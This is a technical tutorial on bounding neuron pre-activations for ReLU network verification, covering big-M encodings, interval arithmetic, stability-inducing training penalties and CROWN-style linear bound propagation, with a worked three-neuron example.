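# Computing neuron bounds for neural network verification: interval, optimisation-based and layer-wise methods

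## What the bounds are and why the verifier needs them

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing, by contrast, checks the network on only a finite number of inputs. It can find a failure but usually cannot rule one out, because the set of allowed inputs is usually infinite. The difference matters most where a wrong output could cause serious harm, for example in autonomous driving or the control of a power grid.

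A proof needs a precise statement, and for many tasks nobody has one. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is very hard to specify when a picture shows a dog, and that with such a specification we would probably not need a network. It is much easier to specify local robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. The usual example is an image classifier. Take a network that reads handwritten digits and an image that it correctly labels 7. The allowed inputs are all images in which every pixel differs from the original by at most ε, say 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network is locally robust at that image if it labels all of them 7. An allowed image with any other label is an adversarial example.

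Attack programs often find adversarial examples, but a failed attack does not prove that none exist. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured how much a strong attack can miss. For one digit classifier and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the attack found a misclassified variant for 39.22% of the test images, while the paper's verifier, which reached a definite answer on every image, found one for 48.98%.

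Questions of this kind can be answered by finding whether a minimum is positive. To check that no allowed image turns the 7 into a 1, a verifier subtracts the network's score for 1 from its score for 7 and looks for the smallest difference over the allowed inputs. If that difference is positive, the network always scores 7 above 1. The same check works for the other eight labels. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) puts more general properties into the same form by adding layers to the network until it has a single output, which is positive exactly when the property holds. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines the sign of the minimum. An incomplete verifier is usually faster but sometimes stops without an answer.

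### One ReLU as a set of linear constraints

The networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, then adds the products and a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation, y. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and outputs x = max(0, y). The neuron is active when y is positive and inactive when y is negative. The last layer usually omits the ReLU.

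If every neuron's state were fixed in advance, the network would be a linear function of its input, and a solver could quickly find its minimum with a linear program. But the number of combinations of states can reach 2 to the power of the number of neurons. A mixed-integer program (MIP) gives the solver all the combinations at once. It is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here one binary variable z per neuron, with z = 1 for active and z = 0 for inactive.

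To write the ReLU this way, the model needs two numbers l and u between which y provably lies for every allowed input. These are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. A bound is valid if no allowed input violates it, and a valid bound may still be loose, that is, further out than y ever gets. In the notation of Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, the constraints for one neuron are:

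x ≥ 0,  x ≥ y,  x ≤ y − l(1 − z),  x ≤ uz,  z ∈ {0, 1}

This is a big-M encoding, named after the large constant M that, together with a binary variable, traditionally switches a constraint on or off. Here the bounds l and u are the big-M coefficients.

The encoding is exact because x equals max(0, y) for both values of z. When z = 0, the last inequality becomes x ≤ 0, which together with x ≥ 0 gives x = 0. The condition x ≥ y then requires y ≤ 0, and the remaining constraint reduces to y ≥ l, which already holds. When z = 1, the third constraint becomes x ≤ y, which together with x ≥ y gives x = y. The condition x ≥ 0 then requires y ≥ 0, and the remaining constraint reduces to y ≤ u, which also already holds.

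The argument requires only that l and u be valid. If −2 and 2 are valid bounds, then −1,000 and 1,000 describe the same network, and a solver with unlimited time would return the same answer from either pair. An invalid bound can exclude real inputs from the model. Suppose y can reach 2 but the model has u = 1. An input with y = 1.5 then fits neither case, and if it was the only counterexample, the solver will report a proof of a false property.

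### What the solver does with the binary variables

MIP solvers work by branch and bound. The solver first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program called the LP relaxation. Every allowed input still satisfies the relaxation, but so do some combinations of values that no input produces, so the relaxed minimum is at or below the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver picks a neuron, makes one copy of the problem with z = 0 and another with z = 1, and solves the relaxation of each. It discards any copy with a positive minimum, since no counterexample can lie there, and splits the rest again. It stops when no copies remain or when it finds a real input with a negative output.

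With k binary variables, the search may have to check 2^k cases. How early it stops depends on how closely the relaxation follows the network, which in turn depends on the bounds l and u.

Take an unstable neuron, one with l below 0 and u above 0, fix y, and ask how large x can be when z may be fractional. The constraint x ≤ uz requires z to be at least x/u. Since l is negative, the constraint x ≤ y − l(1 − z) gets stricter as z grows, so the choice that leaves x the most room is z = x/u. Substituting it gives x ≤ y − l + lx/u, and collecting the terms in x gives

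x ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with x ≥ 0 and x ≥ y, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0). The ReLU follows the two lower sides, and the rest of the triangle is error from the relaxation. The triangle's area is −lu/2, so moving either bound towards zero shrinks it proportionally.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU between l and u. An encoding that uses only the interval of y therefore cannot improve on it, and shrinking the triangle requires a tighter l or u. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the big-M encoding is compact, with one binary variable and a few inequalities per neuron, but its relaxation can be poor and depends heavily on the coefficients.

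### A network small enough to compute by hand

A running example with three neurons shows the size of the effect. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer has the pre-activations a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2, and the outputs h1 = ReLU(a1) and h2 = ReLU(a2). A neuron in the second layer receives

b = h1 + h2 − 2.5.

The exact range of b follows from the identity ReLU(a) = (a + |a|)/2. Adding the two outputs gives h1 + h2 = x1 + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2. The last term equals the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so the sum has a maximum of 2, at x1 = 1, and a minimum of 0, at x1 = −1. Therefore b ranges from −2.5 to −0.5, and the second-layer neuron outputs 0 for every allowed input.

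A solver does not know this unless the bounds prove it. Interval arithmetic, the cheapest way of computing bounds, returns an upper bound of 1.5 for b. Leave the lower bound at its exact value, l = −2.5, and put b = −0.5, the highest value that b really takes, into the formula for the upper line:

| Upper bound proved for b | Largest output the relaxation allows at b = −0.5 | Binary variable needed |
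|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 × 2 / 4 = 0.75 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 / 3 ≈ 0.33 | yes |
| 0 or below | 0 | no |

In the relaxation, a neuron that is always off can therefore output 0.75. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) describes how, in general, a unit with a negative pre-activation can still have a positive output when z is fractional, and how lowering u or raising l directly lowers the limit on that output.

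The phantom output matters because later layers use it. Suppose the network's final output is 0.6 − ReLU(b) and the property to prove is that it stays positive. The neuron is always off, so the true output is 0.6 everywhere. With u = 1.5, the relaxation admits 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the solver cannot prove the property and has to branch. With u = 0.5, the constraint x ≤ uz limits the neuron's relaxed output to at most 0.5. The relaxed minimum is then at least 0.1, which proves the property without branching, even though the bound is still too loose to show that the neuron is off.

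Tighter bounds improve the relaxation, but even exact bounds leave some error. The triangle is the best region for a neuron considered alone, but a pre-activation depends on several inputs, and the big-M encoding does not use how they combine. In the running example, a1 has the exact bounds −2 and 2. At the corner x1 = 1, x2 = −1, a1 and h1 are both 0, yet the upper line allows h1 = 1. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives a family of such cases in which the error grows in proportion to the number of inputs, at points where the best possible convex relaxation of the neuron has no error.

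### Two gains from tighter bounds

The stronger relaxation is one gain, which Tjeng and colleagues measured by weakening the relaxation in their verifier. In one experiment, they replaced each neuron's usual l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as several earlier verifiers had done. (In the running example, this would change the bounds on b from −2.5 and 1.5 to −2.5 and 2.5, and the relaxed output at b = −0.5 from 0.75 to 1.) On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the mean number of cases the solver explored rose from 1.91 to 1,279, and the mean solving time rose from 0.08 seconds to 133 seconds. The total time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds, but 4,465 seconds of that went into computing the bounds, so the solving time is the fairer measure of how loose coefficients affect the search.

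Bounds also make the problem smaller. A neuron is stable if its bounds prove that it is always active (l at least 0) or always inactive (u at most 0). A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because x = y (active) or x = 0 (inactive) is already a linear constraint. In the running example, a1 and a2 both range from −2 to 2 and are truly unstable, so their two binary variables have to stay. The third, for b, can be removed if a method proves an upper bound of 0 or less, which reduces the worst-case number of cases from eight to four.

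Most neurons in a real network can be stable, because the allowed inputs cover only a small neighbourhood of one image. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. In one, an average of 121 ReLUs remained unstable and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. In the other, 546 remained unstable and it took 136 seconds. The unstable ReLUs may not explain the whole difference in time, because the bounds also ruled out more of the wrong labels in the first network (6.6 on average, against 3.1), which left the solver less to prove. Still, the comparison shows that the total number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

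Stable neurons can also be removed from the network. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) delete the inactive neurons, which contribute nothing, and merge the active neurons in a layer into a smaller set. Merging is possible because an active ReLU passes its input on unchanged. The reduced network gives exactly the same outputs on the allowed inputs. On the paper's benchmarks, it had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons than the original.

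Both gains are harder to achieve in deeper networks. A loose bound in one layer enters the calculation of the next, and Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* that the coefficients may grow exponentially with the number of layers. They add that even the best general-purpose solvers can handle only fairly small networks with no more than a few hidden layers.

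### Why exact bounds are out of reach

Using the exact range of every pre-activation would solve this problem, but computing those ranges is NP-hard. Finding the largest value of a pre-activation over the input set is itself a verification problem for the part of the network that leads up to the neuron. A method that solved it in time polynomial in the size of the network would also yield polynomial-time methods for many other problems for which no one has found one.

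A remark in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short proof that computing exact bounds is NP-hard. It uses Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each vertex. For each edge between vertices i and j, it has two hidden neurons, ReLU(xi − xj) and ReLU(xj − xi), whose outputs sum to |xi − xj|. A final neuron adds up all the hidden outputs. When all inputs are 0 or 1, this total counts the edges between the group of zeros and the group of ones. Fractional inputs cannot give a larger maximum, because the total is convex in each xi when the other inputs are fixed, so moving xi to 0 or 1, whichever is better, never lowers it. The exact upper bound of the final neuron is therefore the size of the maximum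 cut. The construction needs only one hidden layer and looks much like the running example.

Settling for less than exact bounds does not make the problem much easier. Zhong and colleagues point out that deciding only whether a neuron is stable is also NP-hard. If an extra ReLU is placed after the output of any network, its stability depends on the sign of that output, and determining the sign is a verification problem. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is also NP-hard to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network within any constant factor.

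Verification remains mostly as difficult when the problem is restricted. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that it stays hard with one hidden layer and one output for any input set that contains an open region, so the hardness does not depend on an awkwardly shaped input set. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), if the network may be deep, deciding whether the output stays within a given bound is still coNP-complete with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Soltanalian's main result is that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the hardness persists when random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 is added to the weights, so hard networks are not just isolated cases.

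These results all concern the worst case. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not make typical trained networks hard, and Tjeng and colleagues settled every image in the test set for several digit classifiers. The results rule out a fast method that returns exact bounds on every network. The practical question is how much time to spend on bounds before the main search begins. Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network, while optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT) solves two optimisation problems for each neuron. Saving time on the bounds may add many times as much time to the branching.

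## Start with interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic, also known as interval bound propagation (IBP), computes each layer's bounds from the previous layer's bounds alone. It is a natural first step even when a tighter method follows. OBBT, for example, requires valid bounds on the earlier neurons to build the model it optimises over. The quality of these starting bounds also affects OBBT's efficiency, according to *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues, 2026).

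### The formulas and their cost

Take a neuron with weights w_j and bias β that receives the values v_j, and suppose each v_j lies between p_j and q_j. The product w_j·v_j is smallest at one end of that range and largest at the other, and the sign of w_j determines which end is which. Adding up the smallest products gives the lower bound, and adding up the largest gives the upper bound:

l = β + Σ min(w_j p_j, w_j q_j)

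u = β + Σ max(w_j p_j, w_j q_j)

The ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). These bounds become p and q for the next layer. The calculation starts from the limits on the network's input and passes through the layers once.

The second form of the same calculation describes each range by its centre m_j = (p_j + q_j)/2 and its radius r_j = (q_j − p_j)/2. Multiplying by w_j moves the centre to w_j·m_j and scales the radius by |w_j|, because a negative weight flips the interval without changing its length. The pre-activation therefore has

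centre = β + Σ w_j m_j,  radius = Σ |w_j| r_j,

and l and u are the centre minus and plus the radius. For a whole layer with weight matrix W, this takes two matrix-vector products, one with W and one with the matrix of absolute values |W|. The first is the product that the network itself computes when it runs, so interval arithmetic costs about as much as running the network twice. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, counts only one product per layer, but each weight enters both the lower and the upper bound.

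In the running example, x1 and x2 have centre 0 and radius 1. Both a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2 then have centre 0 and radius 2, so each lies in [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. For b = h1 + h2 − 2.5, the centre is 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the radius is 2, which gives [−2.5, 1.5]. The interval contains zero, so the neuron looks unstable and gets a binary variable, although b never rises above −0.5.

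### The dependency problem

The upper bound of 1.5 would require h1 and h2 to both be 2 at the same input, which is impossible. For a1 to be 2, x1 and x2 must both be 1, and then a2 is 0. More generally, a1 + a2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. But the second layer receives only the interval [0, 2] for each of h1 and h2. The intervals do not record that both values depend on x1 and x2, so the calculation allows every point of the square [0, 2] × [0, 2], including the corner (2, 2). This is known as the dependency problem. It does not affect the lower bound of b, because h1 and h2 are both 0 at some inputs, such as x1 = −1, x2 = 0.

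The first layer has no such error if the input set is a box, meaning that each input x_j can vary independently between its own limits p_j and q_j. Every term w_j·x_j is at most max(w_j p_j, w_j q_j), so the pre-activation cannot exceed u. The point with x_j = q_j wherever w_j is positive and x_j = p_j everywhere else belongs to the box, and every term reaches its maximum there at once, so the pre-activation equals u. Exchanging p_j and q_j proves the same for l.

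The usual robustness question for images satisfies the condition, since each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. Limiting every pixel to values between 0 and 1 shortens some sides of the box, but the result is still a box. The argument fails when a constraint links inputs. If the running example also required x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the true maximum of a1 would be 1, but interval arithmetic would still return 2.

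Bounds that are exact for each neuron separately can still be loose in the next layer, because different neurons can reach their maxima at different corners. Here a1 reaches its maximum at (1, 1) and a2 at (1, −1). The proof does show that the formulas give the tightest bounds possible from the previous layer's intervals alone. A tighter bound on b therefore requires some information about how h1 and h2 depend on the inputs.

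*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* by Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) takes a small step in that direction. Its example has one input z in [0, 1] and two hidden neurons with pre-activations z + 2 and 2 − z. The next neuron adds their outputs. Ordinary intervals give [2, 3] and [1, 2], hence [3, 5] for the sum. But both hidden neurons are always active, so their ReLUs can be dropped and the sum written as (z + 2) + (2 − z), which is always 4. On digit classifiers, ordinary interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by up to 128.5%. The improved version overestimated it by less than 36.8%, but used more memory and computing time. It does not tighten the bounds on b in the running example, because a1 and a2 are both unstable and the cancellation works only through active neurons.

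### Why the intervals grow with depth

By the centre-radius form, the width of a neuron's interval is

u − l = Σ |w_j| (q_j − p_j).

If all the incoming intervals have the same width, the neuron multiplies that width by Σ |w_j|, the sum of the absolute values in its row of the weight matrix. The ReLU can narrow an interval but never widen it. The widths in layer k are therefore at most the width of the widest input interval times the product of the largest absolute row sums of layers 1 to k. When these sums exceed 1, this limit grows exponentially with depth.

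Actual growth is slower, because the ReLU cuts off the negative part of each interval. In the running example every row sum is 2, yet the widths go from 2 at the input to 4, back to 2 after the ReLU, and to 4 again for b. The ReLU halves the width of an interval centred on zero, so in a network where all neurons have such intervals, the widths grow once the row sums exceed 2. Row sums can easily exceed 2: with 50 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.1, the row sum is 5 and the widths grow by a factor of 2.5 per layer, or about 3,800 over nine layers.

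Intervals can widen from layer to layer even when the true ranges do not. For example, suppose one layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those two values. If the biases are large enough to keep every interval above zero, the ReLUs have no effect and the second layer returns x1 and x2 plus constants. The absolute weights in each row sum to 2 in the first layer and 1 in the second, so the pair doubles the width of the intervals but leaves the width of the true ranges unchanged. After ten such pairs, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges.

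Trained networks show the same pattern. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) plotted the interval bounds of a network with ten hidden layers and found the typical exponential increase. Tsay trained networks with 25 neurons per layer as surrogate models, which stand in for more complicated functions, and then used a MIP solver with interval bounds to minimise their output. For the Ackley function, a test function with many local minima, the gap between the LP relaxation and the true minimum was 17.84 with two hidden layers, 94.92 with three and 777.85 with five. The intervals explain only part of this increase, because each additional layer also adds its own relaxation error. However, they were too wide to prove any neuron in these networks stable.

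### The norm bound that is also called "naive"

An even cruder bound gives a whole layer the same interval. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, call it the naive bound. If M is a limit on the size of every value entering a layer, then every pre-activation in the layer lies between −M′ and M′, where

M′ = (largest absolute row sum) × M + (largest absolute bias).

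In the running example, the first layer has M = 1 and a row sum of 2, so a1 and a2 lie in [−2, 2], as before. The second layer gives 2 × 2 + 2.5 = 6.5, so the interval for b is [−6.5, 6.5], more than three times as wide as the [−2.5, 1.5] from interval arithmetic. At b = −0.5, where the true output is 0, the LP relaxation would allow the neuron to output up to 3 with the wider interval, compared with 0.75 with the narrower one.

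The norm bound is this loose because it ignores signs. It adds the bias of −2.5 as if it were positive, and it allows h1 and h2 to be −2 although a ReLU output is never negative. In larger layers it also applies the largest row sum to every neuron and the largest incoming value to every weight. Interval arithmetic is never looser, since each of its bounds uses the neuron's own weights and the range of each incoming value.

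"Naive" means different things in different papers. Xiao and colleagues use "naive interval arithmetic" for the ordinary interval formulas, to distinguish these from their own improved version. Badilla and colleagues describe their fast method in the introduction as "interval-based propagation", but the "naive" method they test is the norm bound. If their naive bounds do badly on a deep network, that is not evidence that interval arithmetic would do as badly.

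### Training a network to have small intervals

Training can make the intervals smaller before verification begins by minimising a penalty for wide intervals along with the prediction error. The usual training software can compute how each weight affects the interval bounds because they consist of products, sums and maxima.

The simplest penalty is l1 regularisation, which adds a constant λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss. Interval arithmetic multiplies interval widths by absolute weights, so reducing these weights narrows the bounds. Plate, Hahn and colleagues compared penalised and unpenalised networks on 360 minimisation problems, with a limit of 300 seconds each. With λ = 10^−5, the average bound width fell to 5% of its value without the penalty, and the solver finished 352 problems instead of 151. On problems solved both ways, it needed 11% of the time. Part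 of such a gain can come from the network computing a simpler function. But at this λ the number of linear pieces in the function fell only to 82%, so the narrower bounds and additional stable neurons probably matter more. Too large a penalty made the networks less accurate, most of all on the Ackley function.

In the same comparison, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the intervals 13 to 15 times wider and solving times about five times longer. A clipped ReLU, whose output cannot exceed a fixed cap, stops the intervals from growing with depth, but it needs a second binary variable per neuron and cut solving time by at most 7%. The weights of a finished network can also be rescaled to shrink its intervals without changing what it computes.

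Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. Lastrucci and colleagues state as a proposition that this never widens any interval in the network. This is true of the pre-activations in the layer that loses the weights, because their widths are sums of absolute weights times fixed input widths, but it can fail after the ReLU. For example, if x1 lies in [0, 1] and x2 in [1, 2], a neuron with pre-activation x1 − 3·x2 has the interval [−6, −2] and always outputs 0. Without the weight −3, the interval is [0, 1], so the width of the output grows from 0 to 1, which can widen intervals in the next layer. Such cases seem to be outweighed in practice, since the paper reports substantially narrower bounds in pruned networks and solving times one to four orders of magnitude shorter.

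Xiao and colleagues designed the first well-known penalty aimed at stability itself. For each neuron it adds

−tanh(1 + u·l),

where l and u come from interval arithmetic. The product u·l is negative for an unstable neuron, which brings the penalty close to 1, and positive for a clearly stable one, which brings it close to −1. They tested it on top of l1 regularisation and the pruning of small weights, and those two steps had already made a large difference. For a digit classifier trained only to resist attacks, the verifier proved robustness for 19% of a sample of 100 images, with an hour allowed for each. With both steps added, it managed 89% of the full test set at two minutes per image.

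The stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster on digits, while lowering test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A stronger setting left 16% as many unstable neurons and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by a full point. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At the larger of the two perturbation sizes tested, the share of images proved robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%.

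Tsay proposes three penalties for surrogate models. The first is the average interval width, u − l, over all hidden neurons, which directly limits the big-M coefficients. The second measures how far each neuron is from being stable, as the smaller of −l and u for an unstable neuron and 0 for a stable one. The third is the relaxation gap, which is how far the relaxed network's output can fall below the true output at a training input. A linear program computes this gap, and the dual variables returned with the solution show how each weight affects it. Because this calculation treats l and u as constants, Tsay also combines the gap penalty with the width penalty, which covers the weights' effect through the bounds.

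The results below are for networks with five hidden layers and 125 neurons, all trained with λ = 10^−4. The middle columns show results for the Ackley function. The last column gives the prediction error relative to training without a penalty, averaged over three test functions.

| Penalty | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Solving time | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.0 | 777.85 | over 1,800 s | 1.00 |
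| l1 | 123.3 | 88.96 | 1,304 s | 32.86 |
| Stability, tanh form | 124.5 | 740.97 | over 1,800 s | 1.01 |
| Stability, distance form | 101.2 | 12.68 | 492 s | 0.80 |
| Interval width | 99.3 | 8.54 | 470 s | 0.78 |
| Relaxation gap | 125.0 | 0.02 | 592 s | 0.90 |
| Width and gap | 99.8 | under 0.01 | 2.5 s | 0.89 |

The gap penalty almost closed the gap but left every neuron unstable, and the width penalty did roughly the reverse. Only combining the two penalties made the problem easy, but the linear programs made training take about 5 to 10 times as long for networks of this depth, compared with about twice as long for the width penalty.

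The row for l1 makes that method look worse than it is, because its penalty is a sum over all weights while the others are averages, so the same λ means a much stronger penalty. Tsay's comparison on a facility-planning problem is fairer because it matched networks by prediction error. After l1 regularisation, 55 of the 75 neurons were unstable and the solver needed 0.54 seconds, compared with 18 neurons and 0.10 seconds after the width penalty.

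The tanh penalty hardly worked here, although it worked well for Xiao and colleagues. Tsay suspects a weak training signal, and the formula supports this. For b in the running example, u·l is −3.75, where the tanh curve is nearly flat. Lowering u by 0.1 reduces the tanh penalty by only about 0.005, but the distance penalty by the full 0.1. The curve is even flatter for wider intervals. The surrogate models probably had much wider intervals than the classifiers, because they had to cover their whole input range, while the classifiers' inputs were confined to a small neighbourhood of one image.

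All penalties that use interval bounds also inherit the dependency problem. Xiao and colleagues consider this an advantage because interval bounds identify every truly unstable neuron. But the penalties can also apply to neurons that need no correction. For example, the distance penalty for b is 1.5, although b is negative for every allowed input. Tsay expects tighter bounds to improve such penalties, particularly in deeper networks, but every training step would then have to compute them.

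## Carry linear bounds back to the input

Linear bound propagation reduces the dependency problem by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs. It bounds a neuron by linear functions of the previous layer, rewrites those in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the network's inputs are left. It substitutes the numerical input bounds only at the end.

Two groups published nearly the same method within a few months. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) called it CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) came to it from program analysis and called their system DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. Both methods also handle smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

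### Two lines for each unstable ReLU

A stable neuron needs no approximation. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αa ≤ h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),  with any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the upper side of the triangle from the LP relaxation. The lower line, αa, passes through the origin. It is valid because αa is at most a when a is positive and at most 0 when a is negative.

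The triangle has two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, which correspond to α = 0 and α = 1. Keeping both would double the number of possible expressions at every neuron. With a single lower line, each substitution produces just one new expression. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes this as dropping inequalities from the LP relaxation until its variables can be eliminated one after another, without a solver. The resulting bound may be looser than the solver's.

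### Substituting backwards

In the running example, a1 and a2 both lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line is h ≤ 0.5a + 1. Inserting it for h1 and h2 gives

b = h1 + h2 − 2.5 ≤ 0.5(a1 + a2) − 0.5 = x1 − 0.5.

The input x2 cancels because it enters a1 with a plus sign and a2 with a minus sign. Since x1 is at most 1, the upper bound is u = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gave 1.5 and the true maximum is −0.5, so this bound halves the error.

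The last step applies interval arithmetic to one linear function of the inputs. This is exact when the input region is a box, so all the error comes from the lines. If every neuron in the network is provably active, there is no error. The method would therefore give exact bounds for the ten pairs of layers in the previous section, where interval arithmetic gave ranges 1,024 times too wide.

Both coefficients in the example are positive. A negative coefficient reverses the inequality, so an upper bound on −h requires a lower bound on h. An upper bound therefore uses the upper line for positive coefficients and the lower line for negative ones, and a lower bound does the opposite. The choice depends on the sign of the accumulated coefficient, after multiplication by the weights and slopes of all later layers.

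The sample property from the first section, that 0.6 − ReLU(b) stays positive, shows the rule at work over two layers. Take the bounds −2.5 and 0.5 for b, the lower one from interval arithmetic. The upper line is then ReLU(b) ≤ (b + 2.5)/6. The coefficient of ReLU(b) is −1, so a lower bound on the output needs this upper line:

0.6 − ReLU(b) ≥ 0.6 − (b + 2.5)/6 = 0.6 − (h1 + h2)/6.

The accumulated coefficients of h1 and h2 are now −1/6, so we use their upper lines too. These give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, so the output is at least 0.6 − (x1 + 2)/6. This bound is smallest at x1 = 1, where it equals 0.1, which proves the property.

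With the interval bound of 1.5 for b, the line would be ReLU(b) ≤ 0.375(b + 2.5), and the same steps would give a bound of −0.525, which proves nothing. Because the bounds on the intermediate neurons matter as much as the substitution, CROWN works through the network layer by layer and treats each neuron in turn as if it were the output. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, takes the intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic and makes only one backward pass. In this example it would give the bound of −0.525.

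### What it costs

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that one backward pass for one neuron takes about as much computation as a gradient. The total is much larger because the pass is repeated for every neuron. For a layer with n neurons, the coefficients form an n × n matrix, and each step back multiplies it by another weight matrix, which takes about n³ multiplications. Bounds for later layers require more steps back, so the total for m layers grows as m²n³, compared with mn² for interval arithmetic.

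For a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons and as many inputs, carrying linear bounds back to the input takes roughly 90 billion multiplications, compared with 20 million for interval bounds. This is still practical. Zhang and colleagues handled a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### Choosing the lower slope

The upper line is fixed by l and u, but the slope α of the lower line is free, and the lower bound of b shows how much depends on it. If both neurons use the same slope,

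b ≥ α(a1 + a2) − 2.5 = 2αx1 − 2.5,

which is smallest at x1 = −1. The lower bound is therefore −2.5 − 2α. A slope of 0 gives −2.5, the exact value, and a slope of 1 gives −4.5. Interval arithmetic also gives −2.5, so linear bound propagation with a badly chosen slope can be looser than the method it is meant to improve on. Since both bounds are valid, a program can compute both and keep the tighter one.

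Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, so α = u/(u − l). In this example α is 0.5, which gives −3.5. CROWN instead sets α = 1 if u ≥ −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules by searching for the largest change per pixel at which each could still prove robustness. For a seven-layer classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the average limit rose by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and computing time rose from 9 to 17 seconds.

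However, the area is only a rough guide to the best slope. In the running example u equals −l, so every slope from 0 to 1 gives the same area of 2. CROWN's rule sets α = 1 in a tie, which is the worst choice for the lower bound of b. The best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron, which a rule based only on l and u cannot take into account.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the slopes as variables to optimise. Their method, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (2020), is now called α-CROWN. For a lower bound it looks for

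max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)),

where L is the linear function that back-substitution produces. The inner minimum over the box has a closed formula, so software for training neural networks can compute how the bound changes with each slope. The method takes a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, moves any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end, and repeats. In the running example it starts from α = 1 and lowers the slope until it reaches 0, where the bound is −2.5. It can stop at any point, because every choice of slopes gives a valid bound.

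Upper bounds can also depend on the slopes when a coefficient is negative. If the second layer computed h1 − h2, its upper bound would use the lower line for h2. That bound would be 2, which is exact, with a slope of 0.5 or less, and 3 with a slope of 1. For b, both coefficients are positive, so the upper bound does not depend on the slopes and α-CROWN cannot lower it from 0.5.

Better slopes also help later layers. With CROWN's bounds of −4.5 and 0.5 for b, the upper line limits the neuron's output to 0.4 at b = −0.5. α-CROWN raises the lower bound to −2.5, which reduces this limit to 0.33.

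### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slope can bring the upper bound of b below 0.5, and neither can an LP solver, because the relaxation allows h1 = h2 = 1.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which makes b equal to 0.5. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that this limit is general.

Their result covers methods that relax each activation function separately, using only the interval of its pre-activation. For a ReLU, the best such relaxation is the triangle, so none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the linear program built from triangles. They include interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, as well as methods that solve the dual problem, a companion problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound. Even the dual of the original network problem, without any relaxation,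 has the same best value as this linear program.

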